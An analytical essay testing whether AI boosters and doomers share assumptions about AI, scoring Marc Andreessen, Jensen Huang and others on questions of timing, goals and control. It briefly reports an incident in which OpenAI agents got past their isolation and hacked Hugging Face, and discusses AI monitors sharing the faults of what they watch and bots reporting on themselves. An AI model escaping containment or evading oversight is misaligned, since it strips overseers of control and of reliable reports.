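# Do AI boosters and AI doomers share the same assumptions about what AI can do?

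## The claim that AI boosters and doomers make the same mistake, and how to test it

Public debate about artificial intelligence is often between boosters, who publicly promote the technology's benefits and oppose slowing it down, and doomers, who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Few people choose either name for themselves, and "doomer" is mostly an insult. "Safety advocate" is a kinder and broader term for anyone who works or campaigns to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, however likely they think disaster is. Since about 2023, a number of academics and journalists have made the shared-error claim that both camps believe in a technology far more powerful than the one that exists, and disagree only about whether it will save people or kill them.

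The dispute depends on terms that people use loosely. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, two of the critics, call the term poorly defined in *Beyond the Hype* and describe AGI as a system that can do "a variety of tasks" as well as people or better. A good chatbot might already meet that definition. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, defines AGI more strictly as AI that can do any cognitive task at the level of the average person. He reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has in mind tasks where a machine can replace a "median" human. A prediction of AGI therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field, so someone can expect AGI and still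 doubt superintelligence.

People also disagree about whether AI systems are tools or agents. On the tool view, AI systems only do what people direct and have no goals of their own. On the agent view, advanced systems will pursue goals that their makers may not have intended. The tool view is old. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) quotes an 1843 letter in which Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Bender holds something close to this view herself, and objects when people write that an AI "needs" data or "identified" a face, because people build and use these systems. Although they agree on almost nothing else, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees with her on this, and has called AI mathematics and code that people control.

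### What the critics say

An early version of the claim appeared in spring 2023, after Elon Musk and other technology figures signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI development. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, traced both moods to the same people. Musk had spent years promising Mars missions, Sam Bankman-Fried had run the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and both had warned of an AI apocalypse. This argument is about where beliefs come from, and it explains how one circle could spread both hype and panic. The writer conceded that a fear can start on an odd web forum and still be right.

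In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said both sides think that AI is "unimaginably gigantically powerful", whether it destroys us or saves us. It added "Probably true!", which most people who repeat the claim would not. The columnists also passed on a colleague's warning that the view is self-serving, since it puts technologists at the centre of the universe, and that technologies tend to end up big but smaller than advertised. For the danger, they cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Altman. For the opposite camp they cite only Andreessen, who says all the machines "work for us". That quote treats AI as a tool and does not show that Andreessen expects what Hinton fears.

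The best-known version of this claim comes from Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, and Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their book *The AI Con* (May 2025) begins with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked researchers, company staff and campaigners for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", meaning their probabilities that AI would end in catastrophe or turn out well. The answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna think the question was a kind of advertising, because anyone who asks how likely a product is to end the world has granted that it might be able to, which makes its builders look powerful. Meanwhile, legislators lose sight of people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition search had wrongly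 identified him.

Bender explained the argument more plainly in an interview later in 2025 for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. Doomers, she said, believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that it will kill us all. Boosters share the first three beliefs but think AI will solve all our problems. She called this "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Hanna added that many of the people are the same, or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which kills everyone. She said its lead author was at OpenAI, though Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024, before the scenario came out. The example does show that some people inside the laboratories fear extinction. It is weaker evidence about boosters, because a person who works on AI safety at a laboratory need not share the outlook of an investor who wants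 to get rid of regulators.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also group boosters and doomers together, but they identify a different error. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of 15 April (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they write that utopian and dystopian visions of AI tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They prefer to compare it with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. In a later guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they deny being AI sceptics and say they expect systems far more advanced than today's. They think boosters and doomers misunderstand how AI's abilities lead to effects in the world. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, that habits, laws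 and institutions slow deployment, and that a more capable system does not remove those obstacles.

Bender and Hanna, by contrast, think chatbots merely produce fluent text and readers imagine a mind behind it. A run of startling new models should therefore count against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more doubtful of their thesis. They applied the same rule in 2025, even though this worked against them, when they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that a dull release was no reason to accept their thesis.

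Ball's article appeared in October 2026, a month after an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off warnings of extinction. He writes that the line between the camps is less clear than people suppose because "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". His main complaint is that interviewers treat industry insiders as awe-inspiring authorities, whether they make promises or threats, and label everyone else a sceptic. But Ball also grants AI a fair amount of power himself. He says that in the wrong hands it could disrupt essential internet services, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps even help someone to build a bioweapon, though he thinks the last would be hard to carry out.

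### The rival account

Matthew Yglesias had already looked at the same two camps and concluded nearly the reverse. In *What the AI debate is really about* (August 2024), Yglesias writes that most so-called optimists "are superintelligence skeptics". Some expect the AI bubble to burst, but many more are soft sceptics who think AI is the latest turn of the Silicon Valley hype cycle and like that cycle. He calls the whole group normalizers. It includes both people who worry about algorithmic bias and people who want to make money from start-ups, because both are having the same argument they had about crypto, mobile phones and social media. He also objects to the "doomer" label. Few people who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed, he writes, and nobody calls a person who wants rules for power stations an "electricity doomer".

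Bender and Hanna group boosters with doomers, while Yglesias groups boosters with Bender and Hanna. If Yglesias is right, the usual grouping needs to change. But he gives no count, names almost nobody, and presents his view as an impression from some months of reading and talking to people. Bender's account has a similar weakness, since her claim about what "boosters say" is also an impression of a group. Neither can settle the question without examining what particular people have said.

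### A weak reading and a strong one

One problem with the claim that boosters and doomers make the same mistake is that it has two versions. In the weak version, both groups call AI very powerful, and in the strong version, both expect autonomous, superhuman AI soon.

The weak reading is nearly impossible to refute. "Powerful" has no threshold, so it fits both someone who ranks AI with the steam engine and someone who ranks it with the arrival of a new species. People who think a technology is trivial also don't write manifestos for it or campaign against it, so anyone vocal enough to be called a booster or doomer will have called it important. The weak reading applies to the critics too, so if the shared mistake is thinking that AI matters a great deal, almost everyone in the debate makes it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, compare AI with electricity in the second sentence of their essay.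 Ball's bioweapon passage is another example.

The strong reading is worth testing because it can be wrong. It has three parts (autonomous, superhuman, soon), and a named person may reject any of them. For example, we can check whether Andreessen or Yann LeCun has said that machines will have aims of their own. Bender's interview comes close to the strong reading, because "imminent" is a claim about time. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase covers autonomy and superhuman ability, but "tendency" and "potentially" soften both claims, and it gives no date. The Axios line expresses only the weak reading, and Ball's is not much stronger. People who quote all four as one finding are combining different claims.

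### Shared, and false

The claim also has two parts, that boosters and doomers hold the same belief and that this belief is false. Someone can accept the first part without the second, as the Axios columnists did when they agreed that the two camps share a belief but thought it was probably true.

Showing that boosters and doomers share a belief requires comparing what people on both sides say about the same question. Showing that the belief is false requires tests of AI systems, records of how they perform at work, or an argument that the thing believed in cannot exist. Bender's encyclopedia article offers evidence of the second kind. She argues that the term "AI" lumps together systems built for separate purposes, such as protein folding, chess, translation and chat, and so creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also argues that companies infer broad abilities from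 scores on small, finite tests. And she cites a survey of documented failures in which Deborah Raji and colleagues found that most work on AI, including work on rules and ethics, is based on the assumption that the systems function as their sellers claim. Even if all of this is correct, we still wouldn't know whether Andreessen believes in superintelligence, and Bender doesn't compare boosters with doomers in the article.

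Objections to the book also don't settle whether boosters and doomers share the belief that Bender and Hanna attribute to them. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reply, the critic complains that Bender and Hanna look only at the stage where a model learns to predict text and ignore the abilities it gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results. The complaint has some force. As Walters (2025) notes in a friendly review, *The ouroboros of hype*, the book went to press in late 2024, so its verdict on what chatbots can do concerns systems two years older than today's. But even if the objection is entirely right, it shows only that the belief may be less false than Bender and Hanna think.

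If a doomer says that superintelligence is coming and a booster says that it is not, they cannot both be wrong about that. Either may be wrong about something else, and the booster may well overrate what today's products do for a business. But those would be different mistakes, so the phrase "two sides of the same coin" would no longer fit. If Yglesias is right about most boosters, then the strong form of the shared-error claim fails for them, whether or not superintelligence is coming.

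### Six questions

A single number such as p(doom) cannot show what people assume about AI. Two people in Schumer's room might both have answered zero, one because she thought superintelligence was impossible and the other because he thought it was certain and easy to control. Asking six separate questions would show that their beliefs have almost nothing in common.

| Question | What a speaker affirms or denies |
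|---|---|
| Present ability | Today's systems already do much skilled mental work at or near human level |
| Timing | AGI, on the speaker's own definition, will probably arrive within about ten years |
| Upper limit | AI can become far better than the best people in nearly every field |
| Goals | Advanced systems will pursue goals that their makers may not have intended |
| Control | People may well lose the power to correct or stop such systems |
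| Size of effect | AI will change the world more than electricity or the internet did |

The strong reading requires both boosters and doomers to answer yes to the questions about timing, upper limit and goals. Bender's "twist at the end" is then their disagreement about control, where doomers answer yes and boosters answer no. Yglesias's account implies that they split earlier, over the upper limit, and that the later questions barely arise for many boosters. The weak reading requires only that both expect AI to have a large effect, which need not be larger than electricity's.

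Present ability and timing need separate rows because of a habit Bender calls "citing the future", in which promoters admit that a product has problems now but point to what later versions will do. These promoters deny the claim about present ability and affirm the one about timing, so a critic who shows that the current product is bad has not refuted their forecast.

On each question, a speaker can affirm, deny, be silent or be inconsistent. Affirming and denying both require the speaker's own words. A probability can count as affirming. By Axios's account, Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 per cent and thought that otherwise things would go "really, really great". He counts as affirming the question about control because he treats losing it as a live danger, even though he expects things to turn out well. Conditionals and wishes do not count. Someone who says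 that superintelligence would be dangerous if anyone could build it has not said that anyone can. Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president (no relation to the Princeton project), told the Axios columnists that he wants a future in which humans still guide AI systems, but he said "I just don't know" about the doomers' fears, so he counts as silent on control.

Critics most often guess at a speaker's view when the score should be silence. A booster who promises that AI will cure diseases has claimed that it will have a large effect, but perhaps nothing about its goals or limits. "Inconsistent" is for speakers who have said one thing to investors and another to legislators, or who changed their minds without saying so. The four scores don't measure sincerity. Bender and Hanna write that some sellers of AI seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is that they can sell it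 that way. This is reasonable in a book about a con, but accusing someone of a con is different from accusing them of a mistake, and public statements are better evidence of what people claim than of what they privately think.

Narayanan and Kapoor are a useful test case because they have answered some of the questions in print. They deny the assumption about the upper limit, saying that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They even predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They also deny the assumption about control, saying that keeping AI in check does not seem particularly hard. They think people can do so without first solving alignment, that is, without giving the system the right goals, so the question about goals matters much less to them. They count as silent on the size of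 the effect, because they liken AI to electricity but do not say which will change the world more. They do expect profound impacts, and they place their own expectations for jobs at the more aggressive end of what economists predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about timing are harder to test, because they expect society to change slowly but allow that AI's abilities may advance quickly, and they doubt that anyone would know for certain that AGI had arrived. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual path to AGI, or something very much like it, over the next few decades, and asks whether "normal" is the right word for that. The writer admits that this may be a misunderstanding. If the interpretation is right, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of what they criticise boosters and doomers for predicting,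 but over a longer period.

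## Marc Andreessen: AI as mathematics and code that people control

Marc Andreessen was the only booster the Axios columnists quoted. He helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On 6 June 2023 he published a manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) puts the manifesto's length at nearly 7,000 words.

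Andreessen bases his case for AI's benefits on what intelligence has done for people. He says thousands of social science studies show that smarter people do better at almost everything, including school, work, health and raising children. By his estimate, people have used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. If AI adds to human intelligence, he reasons, all of this should get much better. He promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable", and something similar for every scientist, artist and head of government. He expects faster growth, higher wages, new medicines and a golden age in the arts. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer terrible decisions. In Fortune, Shin (2023) described this as a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity.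 The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, objects that Andreessen counts only the successes of human intelligence, which also gave us weapons.

Andreessen defines AI as the use of mathematics and code to teach computers to "understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge" much as people do. He calls it a computer program "like any other", which takes input, processes it and generates output. He adds that people own and control it, as they do every other technology.

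### Five fears and a category error

Andreessen lists five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people to do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He then adds a fear of his own, that China will win the race for AI and use it to control its population and export the means of doing so to other countries. So he thinks AI can do harm, but that the harm comes from the people who use it.

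Andreessen argues that the fear of extinction rests on "a profound category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Animals fight to survive, he says, because billions of years of evolution shaped them that way. AI has no such history and is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He concludes that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also asks what testable hypothesis the doomers have, and how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone.

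Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with an idea from economics about "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition in the United States, sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he says, the Baptists truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if new rules kept out start-ups and open source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is banking reform after 2008, which he says left the "too big to fail" banks much larger.

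Andreessen may be right that large companies would benefit from some AI rules, but a rule that protects incumbents can also reduce a real danger. He has money at stake too, since his firm backs the start-ups that such rules might hurt. He concedes that motives don't settle the matter and promises to judge the arguments on their merits. He then spends a few lines on whether claims of AI danger can be tested, and much longer comparing people who worry about AI to an apocalyptic cult.

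Andreessen asks why people who build AI would warn that it could kill everyone. One explanation he suggests is that warning of disaster is a way to boast about how important their work is. Bender and Hanna say much the same about p(doom) in *The AI Con*. A booster and two of the best-known critics of boosters therefore agree on one reason some AI builders sound like doomers.

### The essay and the six questions

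| Question | Score | What Andreessen writes |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Silent | AI is useful in coding, medicine and law, and medical chatbots are more empathetic than doctors, but he makes no general comparison with skilled workers |
| Timing | Silent | Progress will speed up "if we let it"; no mention of AGI and no dates |
| Upper limit | Silent | Assistants will be "infinitely knowledgeable"; machines that do all human work appear only as a hypothetical |
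| Goals | Denies | AI has no goals because it is not alive |
| Control | Denies | People control AI, like any other technology |
| Size of effect | Affirms | AI is on a par with electricity and microchips, "and probably beyond those" |

Andreessen does not state an upper limit on what AI can do, but he writes that anything people do with their natural intelligence "can be done much better with AI". That could mean that AI will outdo people, or that people who use AI will outdo people who don't. His talk of "augmenting" human intelligence favours the second meaning. He also considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing human labour, and predicts collapsing prices, new industries and "a material utopia", but he presents this scenario as a wish by adding, "We should be so lucky".

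The essay doesn't fit the strong reading of the shared-error claim because it doesn't accept the assumptions about timing, upper limit or goals. It doesn't fit Yglesias's account very well either, since Andreessen never says that superintelligence is impossible. He doesn't discuss it, perhaps because he thinks a program without goals would be safe however clever it became.

Andreessen's wording matches Bender's description of boosters. He writes that "real AI" has arrived and that it will be everywhere, like air, so he apparently thinks it is real, imminent and inevitable. But he means a program with no aims, while the doomers mean a system that may have them. Bender can say that Andreessen and the doomers hold the same position only if this difference, which is the doomers' main concern, doesn't matter.

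### Does being code rule out having goals?

Andreessen treats being code, not being alive, and not acting toward goals as if they always went together. A chess program is code, and nobody thinks it is alive, but it does act toward a goal. On each turn it lists its legal moves, looks ahead through the replies its opponent might make, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score. If you threaten its queen, it will usually save the queen, although no programmer wrote an instruction for that position. If you block one attack, it looks for another. The easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win.

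If wanting means feeling a desire, the program surely doesn't want to win, but it still beats the person playing against it. An AI system can therefore have goals without wanting anything in that sense, and only the claim that AI has no goals would reassure someone who fears what it might do. A commenter on The Free Press, which reprinted the essay, made the same objection, that something can be mathematics and code, and not alive, and still have goals.

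Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is also a problem for his own view. If only living things can have goals, then nothing an AI system did could count as evidence that it had one. His claim is then true by definition, and we can't use it to predict how AI systems will behave.

The chess program doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Its programmers chose the goal, it can only move pieces on a board, and anyone can close the window. A programmer can also read the code to see how the program scores a position. Language models are harder to check. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody writes out the resulting behaviour line by line. People have to study a trained model to find out whether it acts toward goals, and whether those are the goals its developers intended, because knowing that it is made of numbers doesn't help much.

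Andreessen's essay also contains a tension. He says that AI will understand knowledge in ways similar to people, but also that it is a program like any other, and ordinary programs such as payroll software don't understand anything. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since we can imagine a machine that understands a great deal but pursues nothing, like an encyclopedia that answers questions. But the AI tutor he promises acts toward a goal, as a chess program does. It stays with a child for years and helps the child to "maximize their potential", so it has to notice what the child finds hard, plan what to teach next and change the plan when it fails.

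Jacobs calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he discusses its benefits and as mere code when somebody raises its dangers. Even if "compassionate" only describes how the tutor seems to the child, which is a reasonable reading, a system that behaves as if it were compassionate could also behave as if it had aims, and the doomers' worry would still apply. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion but thinks the argument for it is bad.

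### The best defence of Andreessen

Andreessen's view is strongest without his comparison of AI to a toaster. Even if AI systems act toward goals, people still choose the goals, own the computers, pay for the electricity and can turn the machines off. Evolution gave animals a fear of death and often an urge to dominate, but developers have no reason to build either into a product. When an AI system hurts someone, whoever put it to work is to blame. Franzen (2026) gives a current version of this view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. The view fits cases such as Robert Williams's arrest, in which police made the mistake of trusting a bad facial recognition match.

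But this defence depends on people keeping control of AI, which doesn't follow from AI being mathematics and code. Computer viruses are also code that people write, and their writers often can't stop them once they spread. People can also choose a machine's goal without getting the result they intended. Doomers' standard illustration is a "paperclip maximizer", a powerful system that people tell to make paperclips and that uses up everything else to do so. As Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, doomers have long argued that a machine could kill us without malice.

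Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, focused on control in his 2023 reply to Andreessen. Patel was worried about something "potentially more powerful than any human". He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear power station did not want it to melt down, and that biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. Chernobyl is the better example, because whether the institute released anything is disputed. People designed, owned and ran that reactor, so Andreessen's phrase "controlled by people" was as true of it as of any computer program, until they lost control of it on the night of the accident.

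Andreessen thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China gets ahead. Patel replied that much of the harm from this would come from Chinese developers probably ignoring alignment. If so, the race is dangerous partly because an AI system might not do what its owners want, which Andreessen says cannot happen. Even if the Chinese government has a strong interest in obedient AI, its developers may not know how to build it.

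Andreessen's defenders answered Patel that reactors and viruses exist, while a program that outthinks people and escapes their control was still science fiction. One of them said that nobody regulates the laser industry out of fear that somebody will build a laser that cuts through the Earth's core. This was a good objection in 2023, but it differs from Andreessen's. The defenders were saying that AI will not become powerful enough to be dangerous, while Andreessen says that AI can't have goals, however powerful it becomes. The defenders' objection has become somewhat weaker since July 2026, when, as Singal recounts, a swarm of OpenAI agents got past their isolation and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

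### Mathematics and code in politics

Andreessen also argues that governments should leave AI alone because it is mathematics and code. He writes in the essay that plutonium is hard to get, while mathematics and code are the easiest materials in the world to come by, so he thinks only a world government that watched every computer could stop AI from spreading. He wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, and he wants no regulatory barriers at all for open source AI, which anyone may download and change.

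By 22 January 2024, a16z was presenting the essay on its AI page as a counterpoint to a moral panic that was "currently influencing AI policy". The firm was therefore offering the toaster argument as policy advice. The page is advocacy, and we can't tell from it whether the essay changed anyone's vote. The firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), went further on 5 July 2024 with *The Little Tech Agenda*, a political programme in which they called bad government policies the number one threat to technology start-ups.

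The comparison with mathematics came up again in a story that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz told publicly near the end of the Biden administration. According to Horowitz's interviewer, AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, the two men said they were dismayed to hear at a White House meeting of plans to classify progress in AI, as officials had supposedly classified parts of mathematics and physics for decades. This is a second-hand account of one side's memory of the meeting, but it shows why describing AI as mathematics is useful to people who oppose regulation. If AI is just mathematics, then restricting AI means restricting mathematics, which sounds absurd.

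This argument would rule out regulating the software that flies an aircraft or runs an insulin pump, which is mathematics and code too. Regulators check that software before anyone may rely on it. Andreessen himself doesn't think code is beyond the law, since he says that if someone finds a new bad use for AI, "we ban that use". The plutonium argument also weakens his claim that people control AI. If nobody short of a tyrant could stop AI from spreading, then "people control it" can only mean that each owner controls their own copy. Everyone else's safety would then depend on every owner being careful, including the criminals, terrorists and hostile governments that Andreessen expects to use AI.

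### Andreessen in 2026

Andreessen has not disowned the essay. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast in which he defends it. Later that month, in Lenny Rachitsky's interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he called AI the philosopher's stone and said AI and robots were arriving exactly when a slow-growing population needed them.

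But he now says much more about what AI can do. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in May that AGI, which he describes as AI on a par with humans, had arrived about three months earlier. He called models such as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 "as smart as a person", and said that 99 per cent of the time their answers were better than he would get from almost any expert he could reach. This is one user's impression, and experts do much more than answer questions. Still, it changes two of his scores, because he now affirms both present ability and timing. He now dates AGI earlier than those doomers who think it is still to come.

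Andreessen has moved closer to the doomers' view of how capable AI could become, though he doesn't fully share it. A system that is better than almost any expert he knows need not be far better than the best people in nearly every field. But in an April interview for the Latent Space podcast, he named four advances that he thinks have changed AI. Monitor.hr's Croatian summary, *Slušaj čovjeka koji nam je uvalio kolačiće*, lists them as language models, reasoning, agents that carry out tasks on their own, and systems that improve themselves. Many doomers expect self-improvement to turn human-level AI into superintelligence, but Andreessen mentions it as good news. He also argued, according to Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), that AI is not just another hype cycle, which makes him a poor example of Yglesias's soft sceptics.

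According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen said in the same interview that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and contains eight billion people. Monitor.hr reports that he sees bureaucracy, trade unions and state monopolies such as schools and health care as the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about habits, laws and institutions, but Andreessen is much more critical of the obstacles. In 2023 he blamed inequality on the industries that most resist new technology.

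His position on goals and control seems unchanged, but his own account of agents makes it harder to defend. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that he told Rogan programmers would soon be "overseeing an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands. He said that a bot, unlike a human designer, will redo its work as often as you like and never gets sick or files a complaint. A month earlier he had called stories about AI job losses "all fake". CzechCrunch's *Humanoidní roboti, zánik telefonů i levnější bydlení* reports that, a year after talking to Rogan, he expects bots to manage bots that manage other bots.

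Unlike a toaster, a bot that manages other bots has to divide up the job, check the results and try something else when part of it fails, so it acts toward a goal even if a person chose that goal. Andreessen still puts a person at the top who can give orders and turn the system off. But a person who supervises several thousand bots in layers can't read everything they do, as they could with one bot, and has to rely mostly on what the bots report.

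## Jensen Huang and David Sacks: powerful AI now, no superintelligence in sight

Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies building on AI that Marc Andreessen invests in. Most AI developers train and run their models on Nvidia's processors. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* puts Nvidia's value at roughly $5 trillion and its latest quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion, about twice that of a year earlier.

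In *Leading in the Age of AI*, a public conversation held by the Milken Institute in May 2026, CNBC's Becky Quick told Huang that he was probably the leading AI "boomer", and he answered that he was a pragmatist. By then he had said both that AGI has arrived and that nobody can build the kind of AI people fear most. He can hold both views because he sets a very low bar for AGI and an extremely high one for what he calls "god AI".

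### "God AI" and the doomers' superintelligence

On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, Huang described god AI as one system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics, all "supremely well". PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes his guess that "someday we will have God AI", on a "biblical" or "galactic" scale of time. He saw no researcher with any reasonable ability to create it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* goes further than Huang did, since he had guessed that it would exist "someday".

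In the machine transcript of No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics* (2026), Huang argues against the idea that one company or country will own a single all-powerful model. He says that if we took this idea seriously, we should stop everything, because god AI would be clever enough to get around any policy. He meant this as a reason to change the subject, but doomers make the same prediction about superintelligence and mean it literally. Conditional statements don't count in the scoring, so Huang has not affirmed that people may lose control of AI. Still, he and the doomers seem to agree on what a powerful enough system could do and disagree about how far away it is.

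The doomers' argument also doesn't depend on god AI. A system far better than any person at breaking into computers, persuading people and designing new AI could be very dangerous without knowing anything about proteins. A doomer could therefore agree with Huang that nobody can build god AI and still be just as worried.

### What Fridman asked and what Huang answered

Two months later, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman had defined AGI as an AI system able to "essentially do your job", which meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He called this definition perhaps ridiculous, and asked whether such a system was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

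"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI could run a billion-dollar company, Huang called it possible, because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He imagined an AI agent making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, after which the business closed. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would spend a billion dollars, but that would be the company's sales, not its value. Huang soon added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent".

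Huang accepted half of Fridman's definition and rejected the other half. Fridman had asked about a system that could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia, and Huang thinks even 100,000 agents could not have built the company. He claims only that an agent might get lucky once with an app. If enough people set agents to making apps, one may well take off by chance, but that would be little evidence of AGI in the usual sense.

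Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, wrote that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition. He also reported a common complaint that companies like the term "AGI" because its vagueness makes it easy to claim great progress towards it. He had no doubt that Huang knew what headlines his claim would get.

Kahn contrasts the billion-dollar test with two attempts by researchers to measure AGI properly. That same month, a team at Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI with ordinary adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. A system would count as AGI only if it at least matched the median person on all ten. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a team that included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had already scored models in a similar way, giving GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its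 score doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would do. Unlike Fridman's test, both measures cover a broad range of abilities.

Fridman's definition of AGI by money had a precedent. Kahn cites a report by The Information that a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An app that took in a billion dollars and then failed would reach at most 1 per cent of that threshold.

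Huang once used a more ordinary definition of AGI. At a New York Times event in 2023, he described it as software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence and expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), which calls his new reasoning "fairly dubious". The critics are right that the word lost most of its meaning in the Fridman exchange. But Huang stated his qualifications within minutes, and the boosters who spread his claim on social media without them probably did more to mislead people.

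Huang has since redefined "superintelligence" in a similar way. According to a Vietnamese news report, *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, he told the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September that superintelligence is already here if we define it task by task. He gave driving and protein analysis as examples of tasks where AI can outdo people. That definition makes a pocket calculator superintelligent at arithmetic, and it doesn't distinguish such tools from the much more general system that worries the doomers.

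### From "complete nonsense" to zero per cent

Huang's remarks about catastrophe became firmer during the year. In May, Quick reminded him that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI ending human existence at 20 to 30 per cent, and asked whether Hinton was completely wrong or had merely picked the wrong number. Huang replied that Hinton was "completely wrong that a whole bunch of smart people aren't working to prevent that". He claimed, without giving a source, that ten times as many people work on making AI safe as on making it smarter. His answer rebutted a charge of carelessness that Quick had not made, and it seems to concede that the disaster is possible, since many people have to work hard to prevent it.

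In July he went further, telling Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that he then advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, and a few weeks later told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. He also called such predictions irresponsible and not based on science (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*), as well as hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he questioned the motives of the AI leaders who make them.

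Huang's "zero by 2030" covers about four years and leaves everything after that open. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, believes the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is more than 10 per cent, according to Attack of the Fanboy. He and Huang could both be right if all the danger came after 2030. But Huang's "complete nonsense" has no date, so it sounds like "never". That is hard to reconcile with his concession in January that god AI would arrive someday and be able to get round any policy, unless he has a reason to think people would be safe even then.

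Huang has offered two reasons for expecting people to stay in charge. On No Priors he said that as AI gets cheaper, millions of AIs will monitor each one. This would help if the monitors don't share the faults of the system they are watching, but they may well share them if they are copies of a few similar models. He also told Fridman that greater intelligence does not frighten him, because he already directs 60 people who are each "superhuman" to him in their own field. But those people chose to work for Nvidia and presumably want it to do well. The comparison holds only if AI systems will be just as willing to cooperate, which the doomers doubt.

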